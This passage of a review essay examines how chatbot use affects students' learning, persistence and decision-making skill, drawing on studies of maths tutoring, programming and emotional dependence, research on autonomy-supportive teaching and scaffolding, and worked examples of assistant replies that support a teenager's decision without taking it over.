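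GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time, so it could have harmed students by teaching them its mistakes. To check, Bastani and colleagues compared problems it often got wrong with problems it usually got right. Its errors sharply reduced practice scores, but logical errors, the most common kind, had no reliable effect on scores for the matching exam problems. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?" The researchers concluded that students had used GPT Base as a crutch and learned little from the answers they copied. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the exam result itself. For a problem on which GPT Base made no errors, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 points, which could have been chance.

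Students also misjudged how the AI had affected them. Those who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and those who used GPT Tutor believed they had done better on the exam when they had not. This is another reason to doubt teenagers' reports that a chatbot improved their decisions. If students can't tell how much they have learned just after a mathematics exam, they are unlikely to notice that they have missed practice in making decisions.

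The exam came straight after the practice, so it shows that students with GPT Base learned less from the session, not that they lost any skill they already had. In *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, Dolan (2026) adds that the experiment covered one subject at one school, when chatbots were still new.

### Adults who lost their assistant

A more accurate chatbot would not necessarily have prevented the loss. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults and an assistant based on GPT-5. In the two experiments on fractions, the assistant had the correct solutions in advance. Participants worked with it for most of a roughly 15-minute session, then the researchers removed it without warning and set three more problems. The control groups worked without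 AI throughout, and everyone could skip problems. The table shows the results for the last three problems, excluding people who failed basic checks.

| Task | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved by control group | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
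| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test with the AI's help and then lower their group's later score. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that participants took before using the AI. The gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to 6 but was still statistically significant.

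Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of lost persistence, and suggest that working alone feels unusually slow after getting quick answers from an AI. The difference in skipping was reliable for reading and in the first fractions experiment, but not in the second fractions experiment. Participants also had little reason to persist, since their pay did not depend on their answers. Someone choosing a university course has much more at stake and might keep thinking longer.

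In the second experiment, 61% of those with the AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Because participants chose how to use the assistant, this result doesn't establish that asking for hints is harmless. The few who had the AI but didn't use it solved 89%, well above the control group, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The three easy questions at the start would not have revealed this difference. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same limitation. In that study of logic puzzles, people who had asked an AI for help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

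For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several processes at once. All had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had a chatbot that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with the chatbot scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (d = 0.74, where d is the standardised difference g without its small-sample correction). They were not reliably faster at the tasks either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

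The researchers also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the chatbot, and sorted them into six groups. Twelve participants had relied on it to write or fix their code, and their three groups averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. Another twelve had asked for explanations, or had asked about concepts and then worked out the code themselves, and their three groups averaged between 65% and 86%. Like the hint-seekers, the participants chose their own approach, and some of these groups had only two or three members.

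In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of participants told not to use AI used it anyway, as did about 25% in the second, despite stricter warnings. These paid online workers may only have wanted to finish quickly, so the figures do not show dependence. They do suggest that an experiment that forbids AI may underestimate its effect, because some of the control group will use it too.

Anthropic's own account of the study, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), leaves open whether help from a person would have had the same effect. This matters for adolescents because many would otherwise ask a parent or friend. If a friend who supplies the answer hinders learning as much as a chatbot does, the harm would come from adolescents being able to ask a chatbot more often.

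### When AI improves learning

Other experiments have found gains. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), one learning session without AI raised students' test scores by 1.02 standard deviations. Access to AI during the session increased that gain by about a quarter, although students took the test without AI. A smaller gain remained a week later. Students who had used AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated the initial result.

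Fan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which generative AI improved learning outcomes by an average of g = 0.499, and comprehension, thinking and creativity by an average of g = 0.669. These averages are hard to reconcile with the idea that using AI generally makes people less capable.

These findings are easier to reconcile with the losses in Turkey because results depend on whether students still have the AI when researchers test them. GPT Base raised practice scores by 0.48 standard deviations of the control group's scores and lowered exam scores by 0.19. In a meta-analysis, the practice scores would make the experiment a benefit almost as large as the overall average, while the exam scores would make it a harm. Fan and colleagues also point out that experiments often measure short-term performance under structured conditions, whereas surveys are more likely to pick up habitual reliance.

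*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that the benefits of AI did not differ reliably with how long students used it. This is mildly reassuring, because longer experiments should show smaller benefits if gains turn into losses as students get used to AI. But a course in which a teacher sets tasks and grades the results is unlike a private habit of asking a chatbot what to do.

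### How much these tasks resemble personal decisions

The experiments tested only some of the abilities that decisions require. The table lists each step of a decision with the closest thing any of these studies measured.

| Step in a decision | Closest ability tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding options | None | None |
| Foreseeing consequences | Reading code to see what it will do | Lower after using AI, but with the smallest gap on the quiz |
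| Weighing by one's values | None | None |
| Judging advice | Finding errors in code | Lower after using AI, with the largest gap on the quiz |
| Committing | Persisting with a hard problem | Less persistence in two of three experiments |
| Learning from the outcome | Solving exam problems similar to those in practice | Lower after GPT Base, unchanged after GPT Tutor |

Some of these matches are loose, since a person can persist with a fraction problem and still keep putting off choosing a university. The match for judging advice is closer, because a teenager who cannot see where a plan would go wrong is much like a programmer who cannot see why code fails.

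Using AI might weaken the ability to make personal decisions less than it weakens learning from schoolwork. Students often want to finish a mathematics exercise and forget it, so they have good reason to copy the answer, but Nadia has to live with her decision about physics. She must also describe her situation to get useful advice, and she may discover what she wants while doing so. A student can just paste an exercise into the chatbot.

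There are also reasons to expect more harm. The Turkish students took an exam at the end of each session, which gave them a chance to find out what they could not do, but nobody tests Nadia on her choices. Mathematics teachers also make sure that students practise every step, whereas an adolescent who always asks for a recommendation could go for years without comparing two options. These arguments do not settle which effect is larger. The experiments therefore make it plausible that ready-made recommendations slow the growth of decision-making skill, but they do not show by how much.

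### Four weeks with a chatbot

None of the experiments on learning measured whether people felt unable to decide without an advisor. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* by studying emotional dependence, which they defined as distress at being apart from a chatbot and a sense of needing it. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 adults with an average age of 40 to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

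Participants were randomly assigned to one of three topic groups and to either typing or speaking. One group chose their own topics. Another received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. The third received an impersonal topic each day, such as how historical events had shaped modern technology. Neither of these example topics involved making a decision.

Fang and colleagues found that people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the study more emotionally dependent on it (β = 0.10), after accounting for how dependent they had been at the start. They were also slightly lonelier and spent less time with other people. For the same amount of use, people given personal topics were less dependent than those who chose their own topics (β = −0.06). Dependence rose more steeply with daily use among people given impersonal topics than among those who chose their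 own (a difference in β of 0.05).

The finding on impersonal topics suggests that people can come to feel they need a chatbot without confiding in it. Likewise, in the survey of young American adults, few of those who called themselves dependent used chatbots for companionship. An adolescent who asks only about impersonal things, such as homework and clothes, might therefore come to feel a need for one.

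The evidence for this is weaker than the random assignment suggests. The researchers assigned topics at random, but participants decided how long to talk, so those who already felt a need for the chatbot may have used it more. Emotional dependence was also low, averaging 1.45 on a five-point scale after the first week. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one raised dependence. It also did not test whether anyone made worse decisions alone.

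### Whether distress comes before dependence

Distress could lead to dependence on AI as well as result from it. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, tested both directions in 3,843 Chinese adolescents with an average age of 13. The pupils answered questionnaires in the spring and autumn semesters of 2022, before chatbots like ChatGPT were in wide use, so the AI they knew was mostly voice assistants such as Apple's Siri. The researchers predicted each autumn measure from both spring measures:

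D(autumn) = a × D(spring) + b × M(spring) + e

M(autumn) = c × M(spring) + d × D(spring) + e

D is dependence on AI, M is depression or anxiety, and e is everything else. The coefficients a and c show how much each carries over from spring. The coefficient b should be above zero if distress leads to dependence, and d (here not the standardised difference) should be above zero if dependence leads to distress. For depression, b was 0.104 and d was 0.018, but d did not differ reliably from zero. The results for anxiety were similar, with b at 0.078 and d at 0.018.

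Huang and colleagues conclude that panic about AI dependence is unnecessary for now. Their results are evidence against treating every link between AI use and unhappiness as harm caused by AI. But the results concern anxiety and depression rather than the ability to decide, which could decline in a teenager who is neither anxious nor depressed. Their statistical model also does not separate changes within one adolescent from lasting differences between adolescents, and an assistant that plays music or reports the weather gives far less advice than a current chatbot.

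The pupils' motives are more relevant to advice. Those who used AI to escape their problems or to avoid being alone were more dependent half a year later, but those who used it to find information were not (β = −0.010 in the model with depression). The five statements about dependence mainly measured craving, and looking things up did not seem to lead to it. According to the researchers, 17% of the pupils were dependent in spring and 24% in autumn. However, they counted pupils as dependent if their average was above 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), so choosing 2 for four statements and 3 for the fifth would have been enough.

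Research on current chatbots has been less able to determine what comes first. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* (Liu, Gu and Shi, 2026) measured 865 Chinese undergraduates' dependence on AI in November 2025, their self-esteem in February 2026 and their distress in May. Students who were more dependent in November tended to be more distressed in May (r = 0.31). Because the study measured distress only once, these students may have been just as distressed before they became dependent. Academic pressure, which the study did not measure, could also have caused both.

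The proposed explanation is that dependence lowers self-esteem, which then leads to distress. In the model, this path accounted for about a fifth of the association between dependence and distress. But the direct correlation between dependence and self-esteem was very weak (r = −0.08). More dependent students also had slightly better grades (r = 0.10), which would be surprising if dependence had badly damaged their abilities, unless AI was helping them earn those grades.

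*The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency* (Zhu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a survey of 576 university students, also found a link with confidence. Students depended more on AI if they preferred immediate rewards or thought AI more effective, and lower belief in their own abilities statistically accounted for part of both links. The paper calls this "self-efficacy erosion", but the researchers surveyed each student only once, so they couldn't show that anyone's confidence had fallen. Their results would fit Ruth equally well if she had doubted herself since childhood.

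Zhu, Zhang and Zhang also found that the links between these attitudes and dependence were stronger among students who felt capable in the subject for which they used AI. They suggest that such students are better at seeing where AI is useful and building it into their work. Some of what the survey counted as dependence may therefore have been skilled reliance rather than a sign of low confidence.

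### What teenagers report about themselves

Teenagers who use AI tend to describe it more favourably. *Adolescent AI Use and Developmental Needs*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association, reports an August 2024 survey of 1,440 Americans aged 13 to 17. The 790 who used generative AI rated its effect on seven of their abilities, which the researchers grouped under the three needs in self-determination theory. The table shows how strongly each kind of use predicted the ratings (β).

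| Kind of use | Effect on competence | Effect on autonomy | Effect on relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Creative | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Personal | none | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Teenagers who used AI more for personal purposes thought it did more for their autonomy and social skills. This is evidence against the fear that heavy users feel they are losing control of their own thinking, but it is weak evidence about whether they actually are. Teenagers who believe AI helps them will probably use it more, and students can misjudge its effects, as the Turkish students with GPT Tutor did when they wrongly thought it had improved their exam results. The measure of autonomy also covered imagination, curiosity and hobbies, so a girl who makes pictures with AI could rate its effect highly without having made any decision by herself. Older teenagers rated AI's effects on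 all three needs lower than younger ones did.

Adolescents who struggle with their AI use describe it very differently. For *The adaptive ecological trap*, Gong and Li (2026) interviewed 38 Chinese secondary-school students aged 12 to 18 who showed signs of dependence. Teachers first nominated students who, for example, used AI for assignments that their classmates finished alone. The researchers then asked each student six questions, including whether they usually took a difficult problem to AI before trying to solve it themselves. They invited those who answered yes to at least four.

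Based on the interviews, the researchers describe a loop that starts when a student uses AI to make up for something they lack, such as help with schoolwork or someone to talk to. Relying on AI then seems to weaken the abilities the student would need to manage without it, so the original problem grows and the student turns to AI again. The 13-year-old Brazilian who took his troubles to an AI could enter this loop if he got no practice in talking to people, or escape it if the AI's advice helped him make a friend.

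Gong and Li did not test the students' abilities, so they present the weakening of those abilities as something the students perceived. They also chose students who already seemed dependent and did not interview classmates who used AI just as much without trouble. The interviews therefore help explain how dependence might grow, but they cannot show how many adolescents become dependent, or whether those who do were already less able to decide when they began using AI.

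## Autonomy-supportive teaching and scaffolding

In the Turkish mathematics experiment, pupils who could get answers from a chatbot did worse on the exam, while pupils who got hints did not. Long before chatbots, teachers had to work out how to help pupils without doing the work for them. Research on autonomy-supportive teaching is about how a teacher can guide pupils so that they act willingly. Research on scaffolding, temporary help fitted to what the learner cannot yet do, is about how much help to give and when to stop.

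### What an autonomy-supportive teacher does

Reeve and Cheon (2021), in *Autonomy-supportive teaching*, list seven things an autonomy-supportive teacher does. The first is to take the pupils' perspective, for example by using the last two or three minutes of a lesson to collect reactions and suggestions. The teacher also invites pupils to follow their interests, offers choices, gives reasons for requests, accepts complaints as legitimate, prefers "You might want to" over "You must", and lets pupils work at their own pace. Reeve and Cheon (2024), in *Learning how to become an autonomy-supportive teacher begins with perspective taking*, argue that teachers have to learn to take the pupils' perspective before learning the other six.

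Offering pupils a choice supports their autonomy only if they can use it to pursue something they care about and feel competent and informed enough to choose. Picking the colour of a worksheet doesn't let them pursue anything they care about. If the choice is from a list of unfamiliar university courses, they won't feel informed enough to make it, and a pupil who doubts her own judgement might find the list frightening.

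A controlling teacher decides what pupils should think, feel and do, then pressures them until they comply. The pressure may be shouting, a reward or an appeal to guilt. Reeve and Cheon also count impatience as controlling. Their example is a teacher who says "Here, let me do this for you," which sounds kind but stops the pupil's thinking just as an order would.

The table shows two invented versions of a lesson in which Nadia's physics class plans experiments on springs. In both, the plans are due on Friday.

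| What happens | Controlling teacher | Autonomy-supportive teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia groans that they did springs last year | Tells her to stop complaining | Agrees that some of it will feel old, and asks what would make it less dull |
| She asks why she needs a written plan | Says that everyone has to hand one in | Explains that a plan shows what equipment she is missing before the lesson is half over |
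| She needs a question to investigate | Gives her one | Suggests three, and lets her propose another if she can test it with the equipment in the room |
| After five minutes her page is still blank | Writes the first step for her | Asks what she has considered so far, and offers a hint if she wants one |

Nadia may well produce a better plan with the controlling teacher, but she practises finding options and foreseeing what could go wrong only with the autonomy-supportive one. Asking whether she wants a hint might also protect her confidence, since unrequested hints seemed to lower confidence in the Dutch puzzle experiments.

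### Structure without control

Both of Nadia's teachers set a deadline, which is part of what researchers call structure. Structure is clear information about what a teacher expects and how pupils can achieve it. Its opposite is chaos, where pupils don't know what to do or how to do it. Jang, Reeve and Deci (2010), in *Engaging Students in Learning Activities*, distinguish structure from control, which means pressuring pupils. A teacher who provides structure can therefore be either controlling or supportive of autonomy.

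Jang and colleagues describe an experiment in which the way adults presented rules affected children's engagement in painting. Richard Koestner and three colleagues gave some children the rules as orders, and these children were less engaged than children who had no rules. Children who received the same rules with reasons, and with an acknowledgement of how they might feel about them, were as engaged as those without rules.

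Jang and colleagues sent trained observers to 133 classrooms in nine high schools in the American Midwest. Teachers who gave more structure also tended to support autonomy more (r = 0.60). In a statistical model that included both, they predicted observers' ratings of class engagement about equally well (coefficients of 0.36 and 0.38). The researchers also asked 1,584 pupils in 84 of the classrooms how engaged they had been. Only autonomy support reliably predicted their answers (0.19, compared with 0.06 for structure).

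Teachers' autonomy support correlated at 0.70 with the engagement that observers saw, but only at 0.36 with the engagement that pupils reported. The pupils' reports are more trustworthy because the same observers rated both the teacher and the class during one visit, so a lively lesson could have raised all their ratings.

The American psychologist Richard deCharms had argued that a moderate amount of structure is best. Pupils given too little never acquire the skills they need, while those given too much learn the skills but come to hate the activity. In the Midwestern classrooms, engagement rose steadily from low to high structure, which counts against his view. But Jang and colleagues also classify repeating instructions pupils already understand as control rather than structure. By that definition, there can hardly be too much structure, because any excess counts as control. Teachers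 still face deCharms's practical question of when guidance stops being useful.

Patzak and Zhang (2025), in *Blending Teacher Autonomy Support and Provision of Structure in the Classroom*, combined 94 studies, mostly of secondary schools, and found that structure and autonomy support usually go together (r = 0.53). But in one study of 287 people by Lisette Hornstra and colleagues, the correlation was 0.68 in students' reports and −0.43 in teachers' reports. Some teachers seem to believe that supporting autonomy means giving students less structure.

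Reeve and Cheon regard it as a mistake for teachers to step back and leave struggling pupils to work things out for themselves, which they call laissez-faire teaching. Pupils taught this way tend to be unmotivated and poor at managing their own work. If Ruth asked a teacher which subjects to take and the teacher replied only that it was her decision, she would have independence without support, like Marta, whose parents told her to manage her own affairs.

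### What the training trials found

Most research on autonomy-supportive teaching is correlational, so the results may arise because teachers find it easier to be patient with well-motivated classes. Sung Hyeon Cheon, Johnmarshall Reeve and their colleagues have addressed this by training some teachers and not others. Their course usually takes about eight hours over three sessions. Teachers first learn what autonomy support is, then practise it, and later meet to discuss how it went in their own classes.

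In a 2012 trial in Seoul, the researchers randomly assigned about 20 physical education teachers to take the course immediately or later, and questioned 1,158 of their secondary-school pupils at the beginning, middle and end of a semester. Pupils of the trained teachers came to report that their needs were better met, that they participated more willingly and that they were more engaged. They also thought they had become more skilled, and they expected higher grades.

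The sample is smaller than it looks, because pupils with the same teacher share that teacher's good and bad days. A standard formula gives the number of unrelated pupils who would provide as much information:

Effective sample = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of pupils, m is the number per teacher, and ρ is the share of the variation among pupils that is due to differences between classes. In the Midwestern schools, that share was 14% for self-reported engagement. If it was the same in Seoul, the 1,158 pupils, at about 58 per teacher, provided as much information as roughly 130 independently sampled pupils would have.

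Repetition makes up for some of this. Reeve and Cheon reviewed 38 experiments with teachers, most of them randomised. Pupils reported more autonomy support from trained teachers in 35 of the 37 experiments that collected pupils' reports, and observers did in all 21 that used observers. In two follow-ups, teachers were still using their training a year or more later. However, Cheon was first author of 14 of the 38 experiments, all in Korean physical education classes, where pupils get quick feedback and rarely make decisions with lasting consequences.

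Cheon, Reeve and Vansteenkiste later trained teachers to combine autonomy support with classroom structure (*When teachers learn how to provide classroom structure in an autonomy-supportive way*, 2020). The trained teachers' pupils became more engaged and felt more skilled. Reeve and Cheon also found two experiments that compared this combination with autonomy support alone, and pupils gained more from the combination in both.

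Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide a useful check because their meta-analysis of educational programmes based on self-determination theory excluded physical education. It combined 31 studies with 9,433 participants, from primary-school children to adults. Only some of the programmes trained teachers, while others worked directly with students or parents. The table gives the effect size (g) after they removed outlying studies or corrected for publication bias.

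| What students reported | Difference from control group | Change from before to after |
|---|---|---|
| Support for their autonomy | 1.14 | 0.19 |
| Competence | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Intrinsic motivation (doing something because it is interesting) | 0.58 | none |
| Relatedness | none | none |

A g of 1.14 is very large, but students in the programmes changed much less over time. The two columns draw on partly different studies, and some groups may have differed from their controls before the programme began. Results also varied so much that a new programme could plausibly raise intrinsic motivation a great deal or lower it (predicted range −1.57 to 3.08). Of the 36 studies in the wider review, 24 reported no results beyond six weeks.

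These trials measured motivation, engagement, behaviour towards classmates and, less often, achievement, but none tested whether pupils became better at making decisions. A pupil could become more engaged in lessons without getting better at comparing two courses. The broader reviews have the same gap. Mammadov and Schroeder (2023) combined 153 studies of autonomy support from teachers and parents and sorted the outcomes into six groups, from motivation to academic performance, with none for decision-making. Howard, Slemp and Wang's *Need Support and Need Thwarting* (2024) linked supportive teaching to better performance, engagement and well-being across 637 samples of students.

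Initiative in class is the outcome closest to making one's own decisions. Reeve, Cheon and Yu studied 1,422 Korean pupils and 22 physical education teachers in *An autonomy-supportive intervention to develop students’ resilience by boosting agentic engagement*. Agentic engagement, which means taking the initiative in a lesson instead of following it passively, rose among pupils of trained teachers. A pupil who speaks up about what she wants has begun to weigh options by her own values. But she may still choose badly, and this matters for Daniel, who asks for advice willingly but may lack the skill to decide without it.

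### Where scaffolding comes from

Scaffolding deals more directly with skill. David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the idea in *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving* (1976), a study of 30 children aged 3 to 5. A tutor taught each child to build a pyramid from 21 interlocking wooden blocks, which was too hard for the children alone. She let them do as much as they could and helped when they got stuck, using words where possible and otherwise showing them. The 3-year-olds mostly needed her to draw them into the task. The 4-year-olds needed her to point out mistakes, and the 5-year-olds mainly wanted her to check their work.

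Wood, Bruner and Ross described how the tutor caught the children's interest, reduced the number of things they had to manage at once, kept them working towards the goal, pointed out what mattered, limited their frustration and demonstrated solutions. The study had no untutored group, so it does not show how much the children gained from her help. Applying the idea to an adolescent's decisions is an analogy, because choosing school subjects, unlike building the pyramid, has no single correct result.

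Later researchers reduced scaffolding to three conditions. The helper adjusts support to what the learner can currently do, giving more after a failure and less after a success. The helper gradually withdraws support as the learner improves. The helper also hands over responsibility for the task, so that the learner eventually decides what to do next and when to ask for help.

Suppose that Daniel's school has pupils choose a new project every half-term. His teacher could scaffold four of these choices as follows.

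| Choice | What Daniel can do so far | What his teacher does | What she leaves to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Picks the project his friend picked | Compares two projects aloud and draws up a chart for the rest | Rating how much each point on the chart matters to him |
| Second | Uses a chart that someone else has drawn up | Gives him a blank chart and asks what he would miss about each project he turned down | Deciding what to compare |
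| Third | Draws up his own chart, but overlooks a clash with football | Asks whether there is anything he hasn't checked | Finding the clash and solving it |
| Fourth | Compares the projects soundly | Waits until the project is over, then asks how it differed from what he expected | The whole decision, including whether to ask anyone's advice |

She never tells Daniel which project to take, even at the first choice, when she helps most. He weighs the options by his own values from the start, and takes over the rest of the decision as he becomes able to do it.

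### When help stops too early, too late or never

If the teacher had handed Daniel a blank chart for his first choice, he would probably have filled it with trivia or copied his friend's. He might also have concluded that he was bad at choosing, or found someone else to choose for him. Withdrawing help too early has much the same effect as laissez-faire teaching.

If she were still drawing up his charts for the fourth choice, he would miss the chance to practice working out what to compare, and he might resent her help. By Jang and colleagues' standard, her guidance would have become control because he no longer needed it.

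Help that never fades is the hardest mistake to notice because nothing seems to go wrong. Daniel's projects suit him every time, so he and his teacher may both believe that he has learned to choose until he has to do it without her. But on the steps she always does, her help has become substitution, which does the task for the learner and leaves nothing to practise.

A teacher can reduce her help to a single question without handing over responsibility for deciding when to ask it. If she always asks a student whether he has checked everything, he may answer well every time and never think to ask himself.

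Even an attentive teacher will find it difficult to judge when to stop helping, because a few successes may be luck. Suppose she sets practice choices that have a right answer and stops helping after three correct ones in a row. A pupil who is right only 60% of the time has a 22% chance of passing this test (0.6³), so she would often stop too early. Requiring five in a row would cut that chance to 8%, but a pupil who is right 90% of the time would then fail the test 41% of the time instead of 27%, and would keep getting help he didn't need. Since no rule avoids both mistakes, it matters that she can start helping again. If Daniel chooses his fifth project badly, she can bring back one question at the sixth without drawing up the chart again.

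## Can an assistant support a decision without taking it over?

Daniel's teacher could fit her help to him because she had watched him choose before. An AI advisor often has only a few sentences to go on. Suppose Sofia, who is 16, asks one whether to quit her volleyball team. She writes that training takes three evenings a week, that she has hardly played this season, and that her marks are slipping. She doesn't mention that her best friend is on the team.

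A substituting reply might be: "Yes, I'd leave. You're hardly playing, and your exams matter more. Here's a message you can send your coach tonight."

A scaffolding reply might be: "You seem to have two problems, too little time on court and too little time to study. Which bothers you more, and what would you miss if you left? You could also ask to train less until the exams. I'm happy to tell you what I'd do once you've thought about that."

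An assistant that replies only with questions might ask, "How do you feel about the team? What would leaving mean to you? What do you think you should do?"

The table shows how much of the decision Sofia still has to make after each reply.

| Step | Substituting reply | Scaffolding reply | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding options | Nothing, unless she looks beyond the advice | Adding to the option the chatbot suggests | Everything |
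| Foreseeing consequences | Nothing, unless she stops to think before sending the message | Working out what she would miss, which may remind her of her friend | Nearly everything |
| Weighing by her values | Noticing that the chatbot has put exams first | Deciding which problem matters more | Everything, without help in separating the two problems |
| Judging advice | Questioning a confident answer with thin reasons | Checking whether the coach would accept fewer sessions | Nothing, because there is no advice |
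| Committing | Sending the message | Choosing, and telling the coach | Choosing, and telling the coach |
| Learning from the outcome | Finding out how far to trust the chatbot | Comparing what she misses with what she expected to miss | The same, if she made a prediction |

The questions-only reply leaves Sofia the most decision-making to practise, but she may not be able to do it. If she thinks she can only stay or quit, a question about her feelings won't show her a third option. The substituting reply does the least harm if she has already thought the matter through, perhaps over a month, because she could then treat it as a second opinion. If she had only just begun to wonder, the same reply would take over her decision.

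### A procedure for supporting a decision

The research on scaffolding suggests a procedure that an assistant could follow with Sofia.

1. Ask for a first view. Sofia says that she is leaning towards quitting because of her marks.
2. Fit the help to the gap. She has a reason but has considered only two options, so the assistant suggests a third, training less until the exams.
3. Give reasons, and a recommendation if she wants one. The assistant says what its recommendation depends on: "If you mainly need time to study, I'd ask to train less. If you've stopped enjoying volleyball, I'd leave at the end of the season."
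4. Check back. Sofia writes down that she expects to study for four more hours a week, and a month later she compares this with what happened.
5. Give less help next time. When she wonders about taking a weekend job, the assistant asks which options she has compared before it suggests any.

The conditional recommendation gives Sofia the assistant's opinion but leaves the weighing to her. It also makes it easier for her to disagree. She might realise that she still enjoys volleyball and only hates sitting on the bench, which neither half of the recommendation covers.

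Other pupils struggle with different parts of a decision. Daniel may need help comparing options. Ruth, who no longer trusts her own judgement, may compare them well and then wait for the assistant to choose. If her first view is sound, the most useful reply may be to tell her so and add nothing. If the assistant made a recommendation every time, her first view would become a formality.

The full procedure would be excessive for a minor question such as what to have for lunch, and nobody who asks thirty quick questions a day would go through it each time. An assistant could answer most questions directly and use the procedure for a few, preferably decisions of a kind the person will face again. Each trial so far has tested only one or two of these steps, mostly with adults.

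### Finding the gap

*Reflection Before Action* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models often steer people towards solutions, which leaves them less aware of how they are deciding. The same team later built an agent that asks questions and offers no solutions. *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 128 adults, aged 41 on average, who were facing a major life decision. Each first wrote down their thoughts alone. Half then talked to the new agent, which kept a record of the kinds of thought they had neglected. The other half talked to an agent with the same goals but no such record.

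The new agent sorts thoughts into internal ones, such as feelings and values, external ones, such as facts and other people's wishes, and ones drawn from past experience. For each kind, it calculates two numbers:

S = B + E

D = S / B

B is the number of separate thoughts, and E is the number of details that support them. S measures how much attention that kind of thought has received, and D measures how fully the person has developed each thought on average. If Sofia gave four external thoughts with five supporting details, S would be 9 and D would be 2.25. If she gave one thought about her feelings with no details, S and D would both be 1, and if she wrote nothing about past experience, both would be 0. The agent might then ask whether she had ever given up something similar, or ask her to say more about her feelings. It asks less about subjects on which she gave short answers to earlier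 questions.

People who used this agent combined different kinds of thought more in their writing and found it better at supporting their reflection. Those who used the other agent tended to write in a similar, analytical way. The experiment shows that software can look for a gap in what a person has written without knowing which choice is right. It measured language and opinions, and participants did not have to reach a decision, so it doesn't show that anyone chose better.

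### Making people think before they accept advice

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think before they accept advice. For *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues analysed the choices of 199 American adults who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and pick a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table combines these three kinds of forcing, which did not differ reliably from one another.

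| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow bad advice, but they still did worse on those questions than people without any AI. It also brought no reliable gain overall. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once and 67% of the time with forcing, so forcing also led them to reject some good advice. If these rates stayed the same and the AI were right 95% of the time, forcing would lower the overall score from 69% to 65%. With an accurate advisor, forcing would therefore have to be justified by the practice it provides, but the experiment did not test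 whether people chose better afterwards without AI.

The kind of question also matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing before they judged its draft. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to work out what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not make the task more taxing. Asking both questions seemed no better and possibly worse. Participants nevertheless found the question about changing a step more helpful.

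An assistant could adapt the more effective question and ask Sofia what its advice assumes about her. She might notice that the advice assumes she has no friends on the team. Judging a writing plan differs from deciding whether to leave a team, but the result is a reason to try one well-chosen question before a long list of them.

### When questions become pressure

A chatbot that asks questions can still influence how people think about a decision. Soh and colleagues randomly assigned young Americans to spend four days reflecting on their careers, either with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o or by answering nearly the same questions in an online form. They ran the trial twice, first with students and then with a larger sample whose average age was 25.5. In the larger sample, people who had used the agent ended slightly less committed to their plans than those who had used the form (β between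 −0.05 and −0.07) and slightly more doubtful about their careers (β = 0.04). A month later, they were also exploring careers more broadly (β = 0.13), which might be good for someone who had settled too early.

To find out why, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, classified all 17,930 messages from the conversations. The form had asked for each decision once, whereas the agent almost always asked again when people did not choose. Just over half of them then committed to something, but in more hesitant words than people used elsewhere. The more often the agent asked someone to decide, the more doubt they had at the end of the study (β = 0.25), even after controlling for their doubt at the start.

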